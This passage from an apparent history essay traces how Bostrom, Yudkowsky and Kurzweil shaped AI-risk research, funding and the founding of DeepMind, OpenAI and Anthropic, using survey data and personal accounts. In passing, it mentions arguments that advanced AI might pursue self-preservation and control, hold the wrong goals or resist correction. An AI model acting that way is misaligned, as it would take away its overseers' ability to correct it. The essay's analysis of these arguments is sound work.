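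The writing attracted people and money, but seldom on its own. Yudkowsky needed help from Bostrom's institute to start a blog, and Kurzweil's fame to fill a conference hall. Martin gave Bostrom money after getting to know him, and Moskovitz's foundation supported a whole field rather than a single author.

Kurzweil's case suggests that neither readers nor a rich organisation is enough to create a field of research on AI catastrophe. He had both, and Singularity University still promotes itself with the word he made famous, but it produced no group of researchers on the subject comparable to those from Oxford and Berkeley. Organisations spread the ideas they pay people to work on, and Singularity University taught people to use technology.

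Drexler's Foresight Institute is a harder case, because he did want people to prepare for danger and, like Bostrom, he had both a popular book and an institute. But nobody built a molecular assembler, while AI kept improving, which gave Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's donors a reason to fund more work.

The closure in Oxford comes closest to testing what happens when an institution disappears. Several of the institute's researchers, including the philosopher Toby Ord, moved to Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for another $3.9 million to expand. Others went to AI companies, think tanks and governments. They could do this because there was now a field to employ them, which there wasn't when Martin made his gift.

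Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at Bostrom's institute, told Ough that a good part of its research was poor and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She objects to treating AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers instead of looking at the institutions that produce them. If she is right, the institute may have given Bostrom's way of thinking too much influence, by attaching Oxford's name to it and teaching it to young people before they had met the alternatives.

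Ough believes that people would still have invented AI governance without the institute, but that the world would have fewer experts in it and would have been slower to notice the dangers of AI. This guess can't be tested, but it seems reasonable because the institute was the only one of its kind when it opened in 2005.

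## Whether researchers, funders and company founders were persuaded

Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded much of the field, all needed recruits who took the danger seriously. In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people who worked on the long-run future, or were interested in doing so, and asked what had led them to it. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the foundation wanted to know which kinds of recruiting to fund.

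### Open Philanthropy's survey

Rose and a colleague, Claire Zabel, invited 242 people to fill in a questionnaire, and 217 did. Advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields had recommended most of them as people whose careers might do an unusual amount of good. The questionnaire probably took about three hours, and Open Philanthropy offered each respondent $200, for themselves or for charity.

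The median respondent first came across effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, at age 20. Rose thinks most of the influences people described took effect between 2015 and 2018, just after *Superintelligence* was published. The survey therefore misses many of the readers Yudkowsky won over before 2010, and everyone who started worrying after ChatGPT.

Open Philanthropy measured influence in four ways:

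| Measure | What respondents did | Did they choose from a list? |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Named the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do | No |
| Mentions | Described important events and people in their own words | No |
| Impact points | Rated how much each of 34 influences had helped or hindered them | Yes |
| Top influences | Named the three of those influences that had helped most | Yes |

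The 34 influences were organisations, writings and places for discussion, such as forums and student groups. Each influence gained 1 point for every person it had helped slightly, 3 for every person it had helped and 10 for every person it had helped a lot. It lost points on the same scale for people it had hindered. Rose also calculated a version of each measure that gave more weight to the people whose careers the advisers thought most valuable.

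The works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both in the most influential group, which did well on most of the measures. The others in that group were Bostrom's institute, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and student groups, and the works of the philosopher Peter Singer. A second group, made up of OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, did well on some measures and badly on others. Neither Kurzweil nor Drexler was in either group.

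Open Philanthropy didn't rank the influences within each group, so we can't tell from the groups whether Bostrom or Yudkowsky had more influence. Counting only their writing also leaves out the institute Bostrom founded, which is listed beside him, and LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. Open Philanthropy asked respondents to keep LessWrong separate from his essays.

Among the 34 influences, organisations received 60% to 70% of the credit and written works 20% to 30%. On one measure, Rose could also count people who had influenced respondents by talking to them. They received about 30%, twice as much as written works, and several individuals scored as high as whole organisations.

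When people could name any influence, most of their 867 answers were neither a listed influence nor a particular person. Some were broad, such as "EA community", and others had nothing to do with the movement, such as a supportive family. Even the most influential writers were a small part of what people said had influenced them.

### How they first heard

Among the ideas that Open Philanthropy counted as related to effective altruism, respondents most often first encountered ideas about rationality and Bostrom's ideas about existential risk. Kurzweil's kind of futurism appeared occasionally. In 79 of the 217 cases (about 36%), the first contact involved somebody the respondent knew, and no single person had introduced more than two of these respondents.

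Classes at school or university introduced about 4% of respondents to the subject, more than Bostrom's works did. Bostrom was among the strongest influences on these people, but they seem to have usually heard of the subject elsewhere before reading him. Yudkowsky was probably better at attracting newcomers, since the survey found more people who had come through LessWrong or his Harry Potter novel than a broader survey of effective altruists did that year.

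Several people also named Tim Urban's blog, *Wait But Why*, although Rose had left it off the list of 34. Some had first met these ideas in Urban's essay on superintelligence, which drew on both Bostrom and Kurzweil, so Kurzweil may have reached a few respondents who didn't name him.

### What the survey can't tell us

The people who chose the respondents had an interest in the results. Some advisers worked for organisations on the list, and leaders of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes had commented on the questions. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they answered in their own words. It was paying many respondents' salaries and could see their names. Rose advises readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's high scores.

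The list may have distorted other answers too. Rose suspects that people asked whether an organisation helped them may instead answer whether they like it. In a sample of 50 questionnaires, about a fifth of people contradicted themselves by leaving something out of the four most important factors in their lives and then ranking it above something they had included. Some rankings were also based on very few responses, with fewer than 16 people naming each of the three organisations that came third, fourth and fifth among the top factors.

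The survey's most serious limit is that it covers only successes. Someone who read three of Yudkowsky's essays, was put off by him and went to work on something else would not have been invited. Some of those who stayed may have had a similar reaction, because respondents reported negative feelings about rationalist organisations and writings more often than about the rest.

The respondents were not a sample of AI researchers either. According to Open Philanthropy, 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but they were much more involved in effective altruism than even the average person who answers surveys about it. The results are good evidence about what persuaded the people who were persuaded, but they don't show how many others read the same books and were unmoved.

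### AI researchers at large

The writers' vocabulary has spread much less among AI researchers in general. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

Of all the respondents, 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence, which is central to Bostrom's book, and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what a wiser humanity would want. All of them knew something about machine learning algorithms.

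These results fit the conference poll, in which only 63% of 38 attendees could say what AGI stood for. Both suggest that many people building AI did not know the basic terms of the debate about whether it would kill everyone.

Yet 77% of respondents to Field's survey agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The second belief is a large part of instrumental convergence, so some respondents accepted the idea without knowing the term. nablatheta, who ran the conference poll, also asked 21 people at another leading AI conference in 2025 for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Their median answer was 10%.

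This agreement had limits. In Field's survey, 42% also said that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 42% and 77% add up to 119%, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. They may have thought that somebody should worry eventually, but not yet.

Field thinks scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on AI risk, which presumably taught them the terms.

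The survey included a small experiment on persuasion. Field gave each person one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. One reading was from Bill Joy's 2000 essay, which Kurzweil had provoked. Another was by Stuart Russell, and a third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

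None of the readings clearly changed people's minds. Only 87 people continued past them, about 22 for each, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading for five minutes also differs from reading a whole book. People liked Russell's passage best, which fits earlier interviews by Vael Gates, cited by Field. In those interviews, machine learning researchers preferred material by other machine learning researchers, and preferred technical arguments to philosophical ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were at a disadvantage with this audience, whatever the quality of their arguments.

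Kurzweil may have been at a greater disadvantage. Twenty years after *The Singularity Is Near*, one respondent, a researcher, still remembered his graphs and complained that a reading, apparently Aschenbrenner's, "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books".

Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject. If so, AI researchers as a whole know even less about the writers' ideas than these respondents did.

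### Holden Karnofsky and the silence of the experts

A few people have explained in detail how they changed their minds. The most useful account is *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy and written by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy. He wrote it in 2016, soon after the events, and mostly admits that he had been wrong. He describes hearing the argument for eight years before he acted on it.

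In 2007 Karnofsky met several people who told him about Yudkowsky's ideas and pointed him to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good. He enjoyed discussing AI and accepted that a very powerful system might not share human values. But he thought that if the danger were real, computer science experts would say so. Their silence suggested to him that they knew of a strong objection and weren't bothering to explain it.

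By 2012 Karnofsky thought he had found a flaw in the argument made by Yudkowsky's institute, which seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent that acts in the world to achieve a goal. He expected people to build tools instead, which would provide information and leave the decisions to their users. Drexler later made a similar but more elaborate argument. Karnofsky asked the institute's supporters why he should expect agents, and none of their answers satisfied him.

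Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues mostly weren't interested in the danger, or didn't want to seem unserious by talking about it. These colleagues didn't seem to have an objection. In June 2014, a month before *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky wrote that his best guess was that people were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on.

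The release of Bostrom's book then led to what Karnofsky called the "most dramatic update" in his views. He had skimmed the book beforehand and found its message very similar to that of Yudkowsky's institute, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and none of the criticisms Karnofsky saw seemed strong to him. Nobody used his argument about tools. The Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 convinced him that there was no hidden objection.

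Karnofsky's change of mind is clear evidence of persuasion, and it shows what Bostrom added to Yudkowsky. Karnofsky had already known the argument for seven years, but he learned from the reaction to Bostrom's book that the experts had no answer to it. An equally good book from an obscure press might have produced no such reaction.

But Karnofsky was changing his mind before the book was published, and he lists other causes. Deep learning made AI systems look harder to understand than he had assumed, and agents look easier to build than tools. He had come to think more highly of the effective altruists who kept raising the subject, and Yudkowsky's institute had become better run. He might well have reached the same conclusion a year or two later without Bostrom.

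Open Philanthropy helped fund the research grants that followed the conference and later gave millions of dollars to both Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes.

### Shane Legg and the founding of DeepMind

Kurzweil's most important known convert is Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg said that his views on when AI would reach human level went back to about 2001, when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He said the book convinced him that computers would keep getting exponentially more powerful for decades, and that the world's data would grow exponentially too.

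Legg then reasoned that if people had far more computing power and data, they would have a strong incentive to find learning methods that could use them. Better methods would make computers and data more valuable, which would attract more investment. He expected that by the 2020s researchers would be able to train a system on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that big things would happen then. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%.

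Legg accepted Kurzweil's graphs but had his own idea of where the software would come from. His idea better describes how language models came about than the one Kurzweil stressed, in which engineers would copy the brain.

Legg was a software engineer when he read the book, and according to a 2023 profile in TIME, he took his forecast seriously enough to go back to university. He began a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003 and wrote his thesis on "Machine Super Intelligence". His account comes two decades after the event, but he had been giving the same date in public since at least 2011. He still gives the same odds for what he now calls "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

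Kurzweil therefore persuaded Legg about the date, but not necessarily about the danger. On the danger, Legg told Patel only that he had been worried about safety since well before DeepMind. Yudkowsky may partly explain that worry. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits him with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders, presumably Legg. But Legg doesn't mention Yudkowsky in the interview, so his own words are evidence only of Kurzweil's influence.

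Legg went on to persuade others in person. He told TIME that he used to raise the risks of AI with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said talking to him had made her worry about her children's future. She learned of the danger from a person rather than a book, as Open Philanthropy's respondents described.

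Still, Legg found it hard to hire anyone to work on safety. DeepMind's first safety researcher, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but would only work on it part-time, because he feared that giving up his other research would hurt his career.

### Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn

DeepMind got its first major investment from Peter Thiel, who was paying for Yudkowsky's Singularity Summit. According to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, Hassabis met Thiel through the conference and secured his backing. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis giving a talk beside San Francisco Bay in August 2010 about ways of building human-level AI. This was probably his talk at that year's Summit.

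Neither the talk nor the pitch seems to have been much about catastrophe. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) repeats a New York Times report that Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house and talked to him about chess. He said that players give the bishop and the knight the same value, but the best players understand how their strengths differ. Thiel, a keen chess player, was interested and later invested.

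Yudkowsky's conference, which Thiel funded, helped Hassabis find an investor for the AI company he had already started. This doesn't show that Yudkowsky persuaded Thiel or Hassabis that AI was dangerous. A conference on computer games might also have helped Hassabis find an investor if Thiel had funded that instead.

The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is a clearer case of persuasion. By his own account, he came to the subject in 2009 through Yudkowsky's essays, and he later gave large sums to organisations working on the danger. He also invested in DeepMind, which was trying to build advanced AI. His fund joined the company's second and third investment rounds, but not its first, and ended up with about 1% of the shares.

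### Musk, Altman and Amodei

OpenAI's founders knew the writers' arguments before they started the company in December 2015. Musk had talked to Bostrom before *Superintelligence* appeared, and both he and Altman had recommended the book. But they also had other reasons for starting a company, and it is hard to tell how much the warnings influenced them.

Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in 2014, but Hassabis sold it to Google. A LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, reports that Musk then turned against Hassabis. It adds that Musk may have given Google the idea of buying DeepMind by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, who ran Google. Musk might have started a rival because he feared what Google would do with AI, because he had lost a bidding war, or both.

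*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens its history of the period with Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, where Musk and Page, a guest, argued about AI. The title is a fair list of the possible motives, and fear is one of the three.

Altman's reasons are better documented. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which later came out in their legal dispute, he wrote that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. He wrote this privately, before there was a company to advertise, so it is stronger evidence of his reasons than anything he said in public later.

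The email suggests that Altman believed in the danger, though he was also trying to recruit Musk, who was known to fear it. It doesn't show who had convinced him. Hagey emphasises Thiel, whose complaint that technology had stagnated led Altman to look for more ambitious companies to fund. Conversations between the two men about DeepMind's progress also helped lead to OpenAI. On this account, Altman was influenced by an investor's view of a competitor as well as by Bostrom's book.

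Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, had been interested in the subject for longer. He was praising *The Singularity Is Near* to a friend in 2007, according to the newspaper profile that Torres quotes. Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei since about 2005 and that they had talked on and off about the safety of advanced AI.

The first is good evidence that Amodei liked Kurzweil's book, but he may already have agreed with it. The second shows that he had contact with somebody who was worried. Neither shows what convinced Amodei that AI might be catastrophic, or that he got the idea from Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

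### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

It is harder to credit any of the four with persuading Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, because both had heard the argument by about 2015 and neither changed course. Bostrom had asked Hinton in person why he kept working on AI, and Bengio had argued with Krueger by email about whether the danger was real.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds in 2023. TIME reports that both had dismissed forecasts like Shane Legg's and then "abruptly" came to expect human-level AI within five to twenty years. "Both of them thought I was pretty crazy," Legg said. In interviews that spring, Hinton said that the abilities of the newest language models had surprised him and that he had begun to think digital machines might learn better than brains do. Bengio has also cited ChatGPT as a reason for his change of mind.

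In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published that June, Bengio wrote that he had been interested in "the topic" for about a decade. He probably didn't mean that he had spent ten years worrying about extinction, because the risks he says he had discussed in the past were mostly social ones, such as discrimination and the concentration of power. The remark is therefore weak evidence that the arguments of 2014 influenced him.

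A chatbot did more to convince researchers like Hinton and Bengio than years of argument from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But it showed them only that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. Other people had developed the arguments that such an AI might have the wrong goals or resist correction, and Hinton and Bengio had already heard those arguments when the technology made them seem urgent.

The writers may therefore have influenced the two scientists after a long delay, but that is only an inference. The scientists had spent their lives on neural networks, and once they expected a machine cleverer than themselves, they could probably have thought of the danger unaided, as Turing did.

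### Did the warnings speed up AI?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

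Altman was surely teasing when he described Yudkowsky as one of OpenAI's inspirations. Yudkowsky was telling people that companies like OpenAI would kill everyone, so the description suited Altman. But Altman also helped found OpenAI, and he is the best witness we have on whether Yudkowsky influenced its founding.

The claim that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding is reasonably well supported. Hassabis met Thiel through Yudkowsky's conference, and without it DeepMind might have taken longer to find money. Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for building a superhuman AI contributed more to this than his warnings did.

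The case for founding OpenAI drew on the warnings themselves. A reader who believes Bostrom and Yudkowsky about the stakes, but doubts that anyone can be stopped from building advanced AI, may decide to build it before someone less careful does. Altman's email to Musk follows this reasoning closely. Six years later, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whose staff, by Coxon's account, were racing to build advanced AI for much the same reason.

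Neither Altman nor his critics seem to have noticed that the 2020 survey contains some further evidence for the charge. Open Philanthropy, a funder trying to protect the world from AI, had asked its advisers to pick out the people in the field whose careers they most admired. OpenAI scored much better when Open Philanthropy gave these people more weight, because several of them worked there and said that the job had increased the good they could do. Many of them may have worked on safety, but the movement was still supplying a company that was building AI with able staff, and making it a more attractive place for others to work.

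Patel asked Legg how much DeepMind had sped up AI progress, and Legg answered, "I think we have accelerated capabilities." But Legg thought that much of the progress would have happened before long anyway, because researchers often find, just as they are about to publish, that somebody else has had nearly the same idea. He also pointed out that DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures used in a contest that a neural network won in 2012. That result drew a great deal of money into AI.

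Legg has an obvious reason to think so, because anyone who has spent his career building something dangerous would like to believe that it was coming regardless, but his example is still a good one. Hinton thought human-level AI was a distant prospect when his Toronto group won the 2012 contest. Companies were going to invest in neural networks once they worked, and Google could see that better image recognition was worth paying for without hearing any philosophical argument.

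The warnings probably affected who led the AI race more than whether it happened. Without them, OpenAI might not have been founded, and Google might have kept its lead for longer and released its chatbots more slowly, which could have delayed the public race by a few years. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI is much too strong, since it ranks him above the people who invented the methods and paid for the chips.

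He also shouldn't get all the blame. Kurzweil prompted Legg to return to university, and Bostrom wrote the book that Musk and Altman recommended. Legg thinks DeepMind made up for some of the harm. It had a safety group from early on and published safety research for years, which he believes made it easier for other researchers to take the problem seriously. When Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities, Legg said he didn't know.
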